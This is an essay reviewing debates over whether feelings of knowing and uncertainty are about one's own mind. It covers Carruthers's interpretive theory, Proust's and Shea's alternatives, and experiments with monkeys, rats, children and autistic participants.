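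Carruthers holds that feeling uncertain is an emotional response to judging that an action will probably fail. He allows that the threshold for this feeling may depend on the stakes and the person's tolerance for risk. Failing to access a piece of knowledge produces uncertainty only when the success of some task depends on the missing fact, though it can also produce surprise or curiosity. At home, the contestant might be curious about Australia's capital, but on the show she feels uncertain because she has to answer.

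This definition fits choosing a star on a screen more easily than it fits the feeling of knowing. When the contestant feels that she will get the name if she keeps trying, the action she expects to succeed is a search of her own memory. Carruthers can say that she directs the question "what is the capital?" at her memory and expects an answer, without thinking about her memory itself. But her search will succeed only if the name comes to mind, so in predicting success she is at least partly predicting her own thinking, unless she represents success merely as getting the answer right.

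### Feeling certain at the same odds

Spatan applies Carruthers's definition to beliefs, although Carruthers treats uncertainty about actions as more basic. In the simplest version of what Spatan calls the probability account, a person feels certain that something is true when she estimates its probability to be above a fixed threshold, and uncertain when she estimates it to be below. The estimate is about the world, so the feeling requires no judgment about her own mind.

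Spatan objects that feelings of certainty can differ when the estimates are the same. He imagines two doctors, Sarah and Hannah, who have both recovered from a disease and know that their chance of catching it again is 0.001%. Reinfection would be trivial for Sarah but fatal for Hannah. Sarah feels certain she is safe, while Hannah does not and takes every precaution. In another case, Clotilde reads that she has a 0.001% chance of ever writing her signature exactly the same way twice, and feels certain she won't. She then buys one of 100,000 lottery tickets. Her chance of winning is also 0.001%, but she does not feel certain she will lose.

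One response is that high stakes lower Hannah's estimate without her noticing. Spatan answers that we can imagine a perfectly rational person who keeps the estimate high and still feels uncertain. Carruthers's mention of stakes suggests another response, that high stakes raise the threshold for feeling certain, so Hannah needs a higher probability than Sarah does.

Spatan argues that practical considerations cannot change certainty directly by moving a threshold. Suppose someone offers you $1 million to feel uncertain that you have two hands. You couldn't earn it by raising your threshold. You would have to find a reason for doubt, perhaps by persuading yourself that you might be a brain in a vat. Spatan concludes that the feeling comes from evaluating the evidence alone. He proposes that feelings of certainty and uncertainty signal whether it is appropriate to stop inquiring. On his view,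 stakes can bias the evaluation of the evidence, as a defendant's good looks can bias a jury, but they are not part of what is evaluated.

The million-dollar bribe rewards you for feeling doubt, whatever the truth about your hands, whereas Hannah would die if her belief were false. A threshold that changed only with how bad it would be to be wrong would explain Hannah's doubts without implying that the bribe would make you doubt. Spatan could still object that such a feeling is partly practical, and the bribe would not rule that out. Hannah may also feel certain enough but be frightened, in which case we can learn little about uncertainty from her example.

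Even if Spatan's objections succeed, they do not show that the feeling is higher-order. In his alternative account, the person monitors internal signs, such as how easily she processes something, but he says that this does not always require representing a mental state. For example, "This needs more investigation" could be a thought about the disease. He also limits his argument to people capable of self-reflection and allows for other accounts that do not involve metacognition.

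### If people use cues too

Koriat's case against direct access affects how we should interpret the animal experiments. In *Where Is the "Meta" in Animal Metacognition?* (2014), the psychologist Nate Kornell noted that researchers tend to assume animals judge their memories by assessing how strong those memories are. Since people rely on cues instead, Kornell argued that animals probably do the same, and that neither people nor animals need to reflect on themselves to do so.

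This weakens the case for metacognition in humans at least as much as in animals. Many researchers have tried to show that monkeys do not rely on external cues, so that success would have to come from monitoring their memories. Hampton, for example, counts a judgment as metacognitive only if it uses private cues, available only to the animal, rather than public cues that anyone could observe. Many human judgments would fail this standard, including the first-round predictions in Koriat's word-pair experiment, which a stranger could nearly match. Subias and colleagues similarly question whether researchers should automatically rule out metacognition in animals that use external cues, given that people may use them too.

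Kornell's argument therefore supports treating people and monkeys alike when they make the same kind of choice. A person who presses the star to skip a trial may be doing no more than a monkey does. People can still make higher-order judgments, because a person can also say "I don't know this" and has the concepts needed to mean it. But we can't assume that she is expressing that thought when she skips a trial.

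In *The uncertainty response in animal-metacognition researchers* (2014), Smith and colleagues endorse Kornell's call to study animals' errors, which can reveal the cues behind a judgment. They also suggest that animals may share some aspects of human metacognition and lack others. This seems reasonable for abilities like monitoring and control, but it doesn't settle whether animals also represent their own minds.

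### What a simpler explanation can show

Skeptics about animal metacognition often rely on a rule of parsimony. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, describe widespread agreement that an experiment does not demonstrate metacognition if an alternative explanation accounts for the data. This is a sensible standard of proof, because if anticipating a time-out would lead an animal to the same choices as noticing its own uncertainty, those choices are not evidence that it noticed its uncertainty.

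But they are not evidence against it either. Two monkeys could skip exactly the same trials, one because it expects a time-out and the other because it represents its impression as unreliable. An experimenter who follows the rule would credit neither with metacognition on this evidence, and would be wrong about the second. Carruthers and Williams concede this about memory, saying that monkeys might be aware of remembering or forgetting but that the data do not support the claim. Subias and colleagues cite the psychologist Josef Perner's version of the problem, that it is hard to tell from behavior whether a subject is only in a state or also knows that it is in it.

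Considerations of parsimony also conflict. A first-order estimate requires less of the monkey. But if human choices in these tasks were metacognitive, it would be simpler to explain similar monkey choices the same way than to suppose that the two species make them differently. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge this argument about searching for food. They avoid it by giving the first-order explanation for people as well, so their position depends on their account of human decisions.

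Carruthers and Williams add an evolutionary argument. If our primate ancestors had been able to monitor their own thinking, natural selection should have greatly improved this ability in humans, who depend on learning and negotiation. Yet people's metacognitive judgments are at best weakly accurate, develop late in childhood and vary between cultures. One might object that exact arithmetic also develops late and needs teaching, although many animals can estimate quantities. Carruthers and Williams reply that exact arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, so selection has had little time to improve it.

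The evidence about accuracy supports the first-order view less than it appears to. Koriat's model predicts that confidence will be only as accurate as its cues, whether the person is judging her memory or her chances on the test. Imperfect cues could therefore limit the accuracy of a higher-order judgment even if selection had been improving that judgment for a long time.

Carruthers and Williams accept that their view needs tests beyond skipping and searching. They cite a study by Nicholson and colleagues in which people's performance on an opt-out task was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their reported confidence. For searching, they propose having people look for information while rating their confidence in something else. If searching uses metacognition, the ratings should interfere with it more than an equally difficult first-order task would, but Carruthers and Williams predict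 that they won't. That result would suggest that searching and confidence ratings use different resources, though it would leave open whether the ratings are about the mind.

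## Carruthers's view that all knowledge of one's own thoughts is interpretation

Carruthers thinks that the contestant can skip a hard question without thinking about her own mind. But if she judges "I am not sure," then on his theory she works out what she is thinking in much the same way as she would work out what the host is thinking.

### The interpretive sensory-access theory

In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers rejects the view that people have some privileged access to their own beliefs, decisions and desires. Most philosophers still hold this view, though few now go as far as Descartes, who held that people cannot be wrong about their current thoughts. Carruthers set out his alternative, the interpretive sensory-access theory, in a 2011 book and defended it that year in an online exchange with other philosophers.

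According to the theory, people use a single mindreading faculty to attribute thoughts to others and to themselves. The faculty cannot directly access anyone's beliefs, including the person's own. It receives only sensory information, which it interprets using the same unspoken principles in both cases, such as that people know about what they have seen and that their choices reflect their preferences.

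"Sensory" here includes mental images, bodily feelings and inner speech (the sentences people say silently to themselves), as well as sight and hearing. The contestant therefore has more evidence about her own thoughts than about the host's, since she can "hear" herself trying out names. But Carruthers regards this extra evidence as similar in kind to her evidence about the host's thoughts. Imagery and perception share brain mechanisms, so a mental image reaches the mindreading faculty much as a picture on a screen would.

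The theory applies to propositional attitudes, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to stop. Carruthers allows that people can recognize their sensations and images without interpreting them.

### From a cue to "I am not sure"

On this theory, the contestant could reach her judgment as follows:

1. The host asks for the capital of Australia, and she puts that question to her memory.
2. Her memory supplies no name, only the letter C.
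3. She expects that any answer she gives will be wrong, and this makes her uneasy.
4. Her mindreading faculty receives the image of the letter, the silent "Can... Cam..." and the uneasy feeling.
5. It interprets them as it would interpret a stranger's hesitation, and she judges that she is not sure.

She could pass after the third step without having thought about her mind. Only the fifth step produces a higher-order judgment, so Carruthers can call the feeling first-order and the judgment drawn from it higher-order.

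Carruthers made the point in reply to the philosopher Joëlle Proust, who argued that feelings of fluency let people directly assess their own thinking, without mindreading. He agreed that people use such feelings to manage their thinking, but denied that the feelings have metacognitive content until the mindreading faculty interprets them and produces a judgment, for example that one is confident. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which Carruthers co-wrote, makes the same distinction between processing that is easy and awareness that it is easy.

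Carruthers can therefore accept that knowledge judgments rest on cues that do not represent mental states, without concluding that the judgments are first-order. On his view, the right kind of inference makes a judgment higher-order. If the contestant takes her slow recall as a sign that the question is hard, she has interpreted a cue but has not made a judgment about her mind.

Her words don't reliably show which of these she has done. Carruthers says that someone who is asked whether she believes there are clowns on Jupiter searches her memory for an answer to "are there clowns on Jupiter?", not for a belief about her beliefs. She reports the result, perhaps as "I believe there aren't any," and learns that she believes it by hearing herself say so. In the same way, the contestant might say "I'm not sure" as a direct result of a failed search, and judge that she is unsure only afterwards.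 Carruthers and Williams treat spoken reports of confidence as evidence of metacognition, but this makes it harder to do so, because a report can mention the speaker's mind even if nothing that led to it represented her mind.

Knowing one's own thoughts doesn't feel like interpretation. Carruthers suggests that this is because the mindreading faculty contains a simple rule: if someone thinks that she is in a mental state, she is in it. The rule saves effort when people interpret what others say about themselves, but when people apply it to themselves, it rules out doubt about their own mental states. A listener may stop to consider what a speaker meant by an ambiguous remark, but people almost always accept the first interpretation of their own inner speech.

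Proust also pointed out that people judge themselves and others differently. In an experiment by Koriat and Ackerman, people who set their own study time took a long study time as a sign of worse memory, which was correct, while people who watched someone else study assumed that more time meant better memory. Proust took this as evidence of two mechanisms. Carruthers replied that the mindreading faculty had been able to learn the better rule from experience of studying, but had no such experience for the other person. He may be right, but then differences between judgments of oneself and of others are weak evidence against his theory, because different opportunities to learn could explain almost any of them.

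### Essays against one's own opinion

Carruthers's main evidence in the exchange comes from studies of confabulation, in which people sincerely report thoughts they probably never had. In a typical experiment, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favor of them. The experimenter leads some students to believe that they chose to write it, for example by having them sign a statement saying so, and gives the others the impression that they had little choice. Afterwards, those who think they chose freely report much weaker opposition to higher fees, and some report support. The others do not change their reports, although their essays are typically just as good.

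Other experiments suggest that people change the opinion they report in order to feel better. Choosing freely to write the essay makes them feel bad, and the feeling fades once they express an opinion that fits what they wrote. If the experimenter first asks how important tuition fees are, they relieve the feeling by saying that the issue is unimportant, and then report the same opposition as before.

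Carruthers concludes that these students do not know what they believe when they answer. They mentally rehearse possible answers and choose the one that feels best. They then hear themselves give it and interpret it as their opinion. If they had direct access to their real belief, they would know they were lying, which should make them feel worse.

In the same exchange, Dominic Murphy, who is broadly on Carruthers's side, suggested that the students really do change their minds, for bad reasons, and then report their new belief correctly. Carruthers answered that they change only the first thing they are asked about, so the question itself would have to replace one belief with another, and nobody has explained how it could. Jordi Fernández objected that people do not make this mistake about others, since we do not decide what strangers believe by what would make us feel better. Carruthers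 replied that the bad feeling affects what the students say, and they then interpret their own words as they would interpret anyone's. The feeling is not part of the evidence they interpret.

Carruthers described the effect as generally robust in 2011, but it now looks less secure. In 2024 the psychologist David Vaidis and colleagues reported a replication in 39 laboratories that found no significant difference in reported opinions between students who had a free choice and students who had little choice. Writing against their own opinion did shift the opinions students reported, compared with writing about something neutral. But if feeling that they chose makes no difference, the students may have been persuaded by their own arguments, as Murphy's explanation would allow.

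At most, the essay studies show how someone could be wrong about what she believes on a policy question. It takes a further step to conclude that she could be wrong in the same way about whether she knows a fact.

### Skipping a question and reporting confidence

A more direct test compares the accuracy of people's confidence with their mindreading ability. If people use the same faculty for both, those who find it hard to read other minds should also be worse at judging their own. Autistic people often have difficulty with mindreading tasks, so several researchers have measured how accurate autistic people's confidence is. Two rival theories predict that it will be as accurate as other people's. One is that people have separate systems for knowing their own minds and the minds of others. The other is that people know their own minds by introspection and understand others by imagining themselves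 in their place, and that autism affects only the imagining.

In *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (2019), Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, again including Carruthers, tested 21 autistic and 22 neurotypical adults. Participants judged which of two lines was longer or which of two patches had more dots. In one task, modeled on the opt-out experiments with monkeys, they won 10p for a correct choice, lost 10p for a wrong one, and could click an arrow to skip the trial. In the other, they had to choose and then answer "Are you confident?" The researchers also measured mindreading by asking participants to name the feelings shown in photographs of eyes and to describe cartoons in which triangles seem to trick or coax each other.

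Both groups skipped harder trials than the ones they attempted, and they did not differ significantly in how well they chose which to skip. But the autistic participants' confidence was a less reliable guide to whether they were right, a moderate to large difference (d = 0.67, in standard deviations). Mindreading scores explained 14% of the variation in how accurate people's confidence was, but less than 1% in how well they chose which trials to skip. The correlation between the two tasks was only .12.

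Carruthers's theory predicts this pattern if skipping is first-order and reporting confidence is not. The weak point in this evidence is the skipping task. A blind guess was worth nothing on average, the same as skipping, so participants had little reason to skip. Autistic participants skipped about 6% of the 60 trials and neurotypical participants 13%, or roughly four and eight trials each. Scores based on so few skips are likely to be noisy, and noisy scores rarely correlate with other measures.

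The 2020 experiments avoided this problem by having participants bet on every trial. After choosing between two patches, they clicked on a triangle to win or lose 30 points, or on a circle to win or lose 10. The confidence task had the same payoffs, but participants answered "yes" or "no" to "Are you confident?" instead of clicking on a shape. The first experiment compared 25 autistic and 25 neurotypical children and adolescents. The second tested 160 students, half of whom had to judge the feelings of recorded speakers at the same time.

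The researchers scored how well people's bets or answers separated their correct choices from their wrong ones, relative to what one would expect from their skill at the task. A score of 1 means the bets or answers separated them exactly as well as expected.

| Group | Betting | Reporting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Neurotypical children | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Students doing one task | 1.33 | 1.52 |
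| Students also judging speakers' feelings | 1.08 | 0.02 |

Both differences in reported confidence were statistically significant, but neither difference in betting was. In a third experiment, students reported their confidence while judging whether speakers were male or female, and this did not significantly lower their scores.

The student results help to answer the objection that autism might damage two separate systems, one for reading other minds and one for knowing one's own. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* points out that this would not explain why a mindreading task disrupts the confidence of students who are not autistic. Still, individual scores varied enormously, so the averages are imprecise. There was only borderline evidence that judging speakers' feelings did more harm than judging their sex, and judging feelings may simply be the harder task.

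The comparison between betting and reporting confidence is still informative, because the payoffs were identical and a participant could have answered "yes" whenever she would have chosen the triangle. If the results hold up, asking people whether they are confident makes them do something related to mindreading that asking them to bet does not.

### Later results on autism and confidence

Results from other studies are much less consistent, though some favor the theory. In *Computations of confidence are modulated by mentalizing ability* (2021), van der Plas, Livingston and colleagues found that, among 477 people from the general population, those who were better at understanding others also had more accurate confidence in a perceptual task. In their second study, 40 autistic participants scored lower on both abilities than matched non-autistic participants.

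Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, had people bet on their answers. People with more autistic traits were less accurate, among both students and the general population. Yet adults with an autism diagnosis were slower but just as accurate as the comparison group. Embon, Cukier and colleagues (2023), in *Is visual metacognition associated with autistic traits?*, had 360 people judge which of two circles contained more dots, and found no link between autistic traits and the accuracy of people's confidence.

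Studies of memory and emotion have also found no deficit in autistic people. *Judgment of Learning Accuracy in High-functioning Adolescents and Adults* (Grainger, Williams and Lind, 2016) reported that autistic participants predicted their recall of word pairs as accurately as others did. In *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism* (2020), autistic and non-autistic witnesses were equally good at giving higher confidence ratings to their correct answers. *Facing up to others' emotions* describes a similar result for 63 autistic and 67 non-autistic adults who rated their confidence in recognizing emotions from faces.

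Autistic people do better in some tasks. Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual meta-uncertainty reveals enhanced calibration of sensory confidence in autism*, had 52 autistic and 93 non-autistic participants sort tilted patterns into two categories and rate their confidence. They used a mathematical model to estimate how noisy each person's sense of a decision's reliability was. This noise was considerably lower in the autistic group (d = 0.90) in an experiment where the best choice depended on how clearly the participant could see the pattern. The groups did not differ in two other experiments, which varied how common each category was and how many points it earned. *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* (2025) reports that autistic participants were worse at mentally rotating shapes but better at telling when they had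 got it right.

Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Embon and colleagues note that most earlier studies used measures that do not separate how accurate people's confidence is from how high it is. But better measures have not removed the disagreement. A 2025 overview in *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* concludes that accuracy may vary with the measure, the person's age and the demands of the task.

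These results are awkward for Carruthers, whose theory implies that weaker mindreading goes with weaker self-knowledge. He could reply that a judgment is only as accurate as its cues, and that autistic people may have better cues in some perceptual tasks. He could also say that participants who rate their confidence from 1 to 4 are sometimes only estimating whether the answer is right, without thinking about their own minds. This second reply is plausible, but if a confidence rating can be a first-order estimate, then the confidence task that Nicholson and colleagues used may not have measured metacognition either. Their results would then no longer support the theory in the way they suppose.

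### Rey's internal tags

The philosopher Georges Rey argued in the 2011 exchange that people know their own attitudes too well to be relying on sensory evidence. He proposed that the mind attaches tags to the outputs of its processes, much as a computer marks a text document ".doc" and a photograph ".jpg". A person who doubts something could recognize her doubt by its tag. She might also use mindreading, but the tag would give her nonsensory information about herself that nobody else could have.

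Rey's main examples are cases with almost no behavior to interpret. He imagines lying awake with an aching leg, an advertising jingle in his head, images of Paris and a sudden memory of an argument with a neighbor. The memory would fit resentment, guilt, shame or irritation at the city for not marking the property line, yet he knows at once which of these he feels. The principles we use to explain other people's actions help little here, because we usually ask what the person is trying to achieve, and images that drift through the mind at night do not seem to have a purpose.

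Carruthers answered that we could hear our own inner speech as hopeful or doubtful, just as we hear a friend on the telephone that way from her words alone. He added that emotions come with facial expressions and postures, which a person can feel in her own body even when they are slight. We may also experience an image as wrong or threatening from the start, just as we see an object as a car. Carruthers also pointed out that nobody has tested Rey's claim that people are reliable in such cases, and that people forget most of their idle thoughts before they could check them against anything.

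Rey and Carruthers also disagreed about what mistakes show. Rey compared confabulation to the way people miss things in plain sight when their attention is elsewhere. People could likewise fail to notice a tag that is there, so their mistakes would not prove that there are no tags. Carruthers objected that this could explain any mistake after the fact. His own theory predicts that people will go wrong about themselves when the evidence would mislead them about someone else.

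Carruthers is more convincing on this last point, but his answers to the insomnia case mostly sketch what might happen. If an image can arrive marked as wrong or threatening, it is also less clear how much his view differs from Rey's. The remaining difference is that Carruthers's marks are about the world, as when the neighbor's remark seems unfair, whereas Rey's identify the person's own attitude.

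Koriat's experiments do not settle the matter, because the contestant can ask herself whether the name is stored in her memory or whether she is in doubt at this moment. Koriat's students seemed to have no tag that answered the first question, since both right and wrong letters raised their confidence. But Rey's tags belong to current attitudes, so the contestant could infer from cues that she probably knows the name and still be directly aware of doubting it.

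### How well the theory fits the evidence

Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, reviewed the first ten years of research on the theory and judged that it still fitted the evidence. He tested six predictions:

- People do not attribute attitudes to themselves without some sensory cue.
- Children become able to attribute a mental state to themselves and to others at about the same time.
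- Damage to one ability goes with damage to the other, and both use the same brain regions.
- Without training, people are not very good at monitoring their own attitudes.
- Cues that would mislead people about others also mislead them about themselves.
- Animals that can attribute a mental state to others can also attribute it to themselves.

Some of the better support comes from cases where cues mislead people. In experiments on "choice blindness", people sometimes confirm having made one decision when they made another. For the first prediction, Rimkevičius considered Rey's quiet moments. When researchers sampled the thoughts of people resting in a brain scanner, they found plenty of images and other sensory cues, although the samples were very small.

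The prediction about animals fared worst. Great apes have passed a test that required them to take account of another individual's false belief, but there is no evidence that they can attribute false beliefs to themselves. Rimkevičius suggests that apes may have evolved mindreading without yet applying it to themselves, or that the evolutionary claim matters less than the claims about people. He also describes a patient who made inappropriate movements with both hands but said he intended only the right hand's. It is hard to explain this difference by a fault in a single mindreading faculty, but theories of introspection have the same difficulty.

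His verdict depends partly on such replies, which defend the theory by requiring less of it. He also considers the 2019 study of autistic adults perhaps the most important new evidence for the theory, but several of the contrary findings on autism came later.

### What a judge needs

Some philosophers think Carruthers does not go far enough. On a view derived from Wilfrid Sellars, people know even their sensations and images by interpretation, because any statement about one's own mind applies an everyday theory of how minds work. The contestant would need such a theory to judge both that she is picturing the letter C and that she is unsure of the answer. She could have the image without the theory, and the image could still make her hesitate.

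Others think he goes too far in claiming that people interpret themselves and others with a single faculty. Fuller, another participant in the exchange, pointed out that there might be two separate faculties that work in similar ways. Carruthers answered that both tasks concern mental states and seem to involve the same network of brain regions. The dispute matters for psychology, but the contestant's judgment would be just as much about her mind if she reached it with a separate faculty for self-interpretation.

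The theory does require the judge to have some concept or model of mental states and apply it to itself. The concept can be simple. Carruthers and Williams suggest that infants start with a few basic ones, such as thinking, wanting and seeing. The judge doesn't have to be aware of applying the concept, since the mindreading faculty works largely outside awareness. But having the concept is not enough if the judge applies it only to others, and responding to one's own hesitation is not enough either. A quiz show contestant with no concept of knowing could learn to pass whenever an answer came slowly, and she might do well, but she could not judge that she didn't know the answer.

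## Views on which feelings monitor thinking without concepts of thought

By Carruthers's standard, a contestant who passes whenever an answer comes slowly, but has no concept of knowing, is not engaged in metacognition. Joëlle Proust thinks this is metacognition, because the contestant keeps track of how her own thinking is going and acts on it. Nicholas Shea goes further and argues that feelings that track thinking in this way can represent it, even in a person who has no concepts of thought. In 2022, Carruthers and Williams accepted that a few signals do something similar.

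### How a search can feel promising

Proust calls the contestant's ability procedural metacognition, which is monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity through feelings, without concepts of mental states. A cognitive activity is one done to get information, such as recalling a name or making out a distant shape. Conceptual metacognition instead relies on beliefs about oneself and the task, such as "I'm bad at capitals."

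Proust, in *How does metacognition work?*, considers someone who feels that she knows a name but can't retrieve it. On Proust's account, her feeling depends on properties of the search itself, whatever the name is, such as how soon something comes to mind, how strongly neurons fire, and how coherent their activity is. She does not inspect the stored name, as the direct-access account claims, and she does not have to interpret herself, as Carruthers thinks. Similarly, a mechanic can hear that an engine is running badly without knowing where the car is going.

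On this account, the contestant's feeling arises and changes as follows:

1. She searches her memory for the capital of Australia.
2. Her brain registers how the search is going, for example how quickly anything comes to mind.
3. It compares this with a threshold learned from earlier successes and failures.
4. The comparison produces a good or bad feeling, which may be strong or weak.
5. She keeps searching or passes, depending on the feeling and on what a wrong answer would cost.
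6. The outcome adjusts the threshold for next time.

Because the feeling comes in degrees, she can weigh it against the prize money or the time left.

Proust holds that the feeling is metacognitive because it evaluates the contestant's search and guides what she does next. But Proust denies that it is metarepresentational. For Proust, a metarepresentation refers to the content of another representation and requires concepts, as "I believe that the capital is Canberra" does. The contestant experiences the feeling as something like "this is difficult," which does not refer to a belief or to Canberra.

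### Children, rats and the charge of triviality

If this ability does not depend on mindreading, children should have it before they can describe their own minds. Paulus, Proust and Sodian taught three-and-a-half-year-olds which objects went with which animals, tested them, and had them rate their confidence on a row of five smileys. The children's ratings did not differ between right and wrong answers, but the children looked longer at the confident smileys when they had answered correctly. In another study, three-year-olds skipped trials adaptively, and their success at this was unrelated to their scores on false-belief tests, a standard measure of mindreading.

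Goupil and Kouider tested infants of 12 and 18 months, who watched an experimenter hide a toy in one of two boxes. After a delay, the infants pointed to a box and searched it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the experimenters could measure how long each infant kept trying. How long the infants persisted depended on both the delay and whether they had chosen correctly. Proust takes this as evidence of confidence rather than strength of memory. But memories can differ in strength after the same delay, and a stronger memory is more likely to be right, so the infants may have persisted simply because they remembered better.

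Proust's evidence from rats is harder to explain by what the animal perceives or expects to gain. Kepecs and Mainen had rats identify the main component of a mixture of odors and then wait several seconds for a reward, with the option of giving up and starting again. Even with the same mixture, the rats' willingness to wait varied with whether they had chosen correctly. The activity of about 20% of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted the accuracy of the choice rather than the expected reward. This suggests that confidence is separate from the anticipation of food, but "this choice is correct" could still be a thought about the odor.

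Carruthers objects that if any detection of one's own ignorance counts as implicit metacognition, the notion becomes trivial, because much of the brain monitors and predicts its own activity. When someone reaches for a cup, for example, her motor system predicts the movement and corrects errors. Proust answers that metacognition must guide a person's decisions through conscious feelings, which she can follow or ignore, and must control an activity that aims at information. Someone at the edge of a stream normally asks herself whether she can jump it, not whether she knows enough to do so.

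A novelist who commented on Proust's post asked whether squinting would count. Proust replied that it would, because squinting is a way of trying to see. The narrowing of the pupil in bright light does not count, because its function is to protect the eye.

These requirements answer the triviality objection, but they classify processes by what they do, so a feeling could meet all of them and still represent only the difficulty of the question.

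### What study time means for oneself and for others

Proust and Carruthers disagree most directly about the study-time experiment they discussed in their 2011 exchange. In *Metacognition and mindreading*, Koriat and Ackerman (2010) had 40 students study word pairs for as long as they wanted and predict their recall of each pair. The students also watched video clips, randomly cut to 5 or 10 seconds, of another student doing the task, and predicted her recall. They could see her face but not the words. Half studied first and half watched first. In a later experiment, 25 other students studied without making predictions and then watched the video.

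| Whose recall people predicted | Short study time | Long study time |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, before watching | 75% | 54% |
| Another student's, before studying | 58% | 54% |
| Another student's, after studying and predicting | 70% | 53% |
| Another student's, after studying only | 61% | 56% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows were not statistically significant. Learners who studied first correctly expected to recall fewer of the pairs that had taken them longer to study. They recalled 72% of those pairs and 83% of the quicker ones. Yet 38 of the 40 participants said they had based predictions of their own recall on how related the words were.

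Proust inferred two mechanisms because learners pick up unconscious rules from doing the task, while observers have to rely on a theory. She said the observers held the wrong theory, that longer study means better recall. This overstates the result, because of the 15 who watched first and said they had used study time, nine expected longer study to go with worse recall and six with better recall. In another experiment, which used unrelated words, observers leaned slightly toward the wrong theory, but the difference was again not significant. The learners' rule was not much use there either. They expected to recall fewer of the pairs they studied longer, but recalled 47% of those and 48% of the pairs they studied more quickly.

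Carruthers replied that the mindreading faculty had learned the rule from the person's own studying. He added that people would not notice the rule, because they can't normally inspect how the faculty works. The lack of awareness that Proust cites is therefore not evidence against his view.

The fourth row of the table complicates this reply. People used the rule for someone else only after both studying and predicting their own recall. Koriat and Ackerman suggest that people who make predictions notice that their predictions are lower after longer study, and turn this pattern into a rule they can apply to others. In the group that had studied and predicted first, 14 of the 15 who said they used study time expected longer study to go with worse recall.

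Carruthers could answer that the faculty's original rule applies to effort a person feels, and an observer cannot feel the student's effort. Koriat and Ackerman acknowledge that people might then judge themselves and others differently even if they used the same faculty. The random clips also removed the normal connection between study time and difficulty, so any signs of effort in the student's face may not have matched the length of the clip.

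Later work suggests that people interpret study time even when it is their own. They predict worse recall after longer study when a pair's difficulty determines the time, but better recall when they choose to work harder on more important items. Koriat, Nussinson and Ackerman (2014), in *Judgments of Learning Depend on How Learners Interpret Study Effort*, led people to see differences in study time in one of these two ways, and found that the interpretation affected their predictions. This fits Carruthers's view that cues need interpretation, but the interpretation could be as simple as "this pair was hard," which is not about a mind.

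### From a feeling to "I know this"

Arango-Muñoz (2014), in *Metacognitive Feelings, Self-Ascriptions and Mental Actions*, agrees with Proust that feelings can guide a search on their own. But he also holds, much as Carruthers does, that when someone goes on to judge that she knows the answer, her mindreading faculty interprets the feeling in light of the task.

The model builds on an argument by the philosopher Jérôme Dokic. People can answer "Do you believe that Lima is the capital of Peru?" by thinking about Peru. But someone can truthfully say yes to "Do you know what the capital of Peru is?" before any city comes to mind. That person must be relying on something other than a thought about Peru, and Dokic proposes that it is a feeling of knowing. He compares such feelings to a water diviner's bodily sensations, which are useful if they reliably occur where there is water underground.

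Dokic says the content of these feelings is "I can do this," where "this" is the task. Arango-Muñoz describes it as a positive or negative evaluation, which can also be directed at the particular information the person is looking for. Neither description settles whether the feeling is higher-order. "I can do this" is ambiguous in the same way as the contestant's 70%, since it could be about her memory or only about her chances of success.

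### How a feeling could represent thinking

Shea's account allows a feeling to be about thinking before anyone interprets it. Consider two arguments about a card:

- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top, so it is red at the bottom.
- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom, so it is not blue at the top.

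Shea proposes that each step in reasoning comes with a feeling of reliability. The feeling grows stronger when a pattern of reasoning works well and weaker when it leads to contradictions or failed plans. It affects whether a reasoner accepts the conclusion or stops to check. She can have the feeling without any concept of reliability. This is still a hypothesis, since psychologists have mostly studied people's confidence in conclusions, not in the steps behind them.

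For Shea, a signal is metarepresentational if whether it is correct depends on the content of a mental representation or on how well a cognitive process works. To find out what a signal represents, he looks at what it correlates with and how the rest of the mind uses it. The feeling of reliability roughly tracks whether a step in reasoning is reliable, so people reason better when they rely on it. Shea concludes that it means something like "this transition is reliable." A transition is reliable if its conclusion is likely to be true when its premises are. Someone can also doubt a conclusion merely because it sounds implausible, but that doubt could be entirely about the world.

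Shea had already argued in 2014 that a much simpler signal, the reward prediction error, is metarepresentational. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain produce this signal, which indicates how much larger or smaller a reward is than expected. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about Shea's paper, quotes its conclusion that these signals "carry metarepresentational contents."

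Suppose a monkey expects two drops of juice from a lever and gets five. The error is 5 − 2 = +3. If the monkey's brain corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error, the new estimate is 2.3 drops. On Shea's account, as summarized in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, the error signal indicates that the stored estimate is inaccurate. It does not indicate how much juice arrived, because the error would also be +3 if the monkey expected nothing and got three drops.

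On Shea's reading, the signal means that the monkey's estimate was too low. A skeptic could say that it means only "more juice than usual," which is first-order. But suppose that the lever normally gives five drops and the monkey expects two because it has rarely used the lever. When it gets five drops, the signal is +3 and moves the estimate in the right direction. Shea's reading makes this signal true, while the skeptic's makes it false just when it is correcting a mistake, because five drops is no more than usual.

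This is a good argument for a modest kind of higher-order representation, which rodents and perhaps insects may have, but it does not show that the feeling of knowing is higher-order. The prediction error compares a stored estimate with an outcome, whereas the contestant feels that she knows the name before she learns whether she is right. By Shea's criteria, her feeling would be higher-order if her mind relied on it because it tracked the state of her memory or the success of her search, and first-order if her mind relied on it only because it tracked easy questions.

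### What Carruthers and Williams concede

Shea cites Carruthers and Williams as agreeing that a metarepresentation does not have to be conceptual. In 2022 they distinguished model-based metacognition, which uses at least a simplified model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents one's own mental states or processes without such a model.

They defended two examples of the model-free kind. One is a representation with the content "unknown", which they think is involved in curiosity, interest and failed searches of memory. The other is a signal that represents how heavily a task uses executive resources. Animals and people use this signal when deciding how much mental effort to put in.

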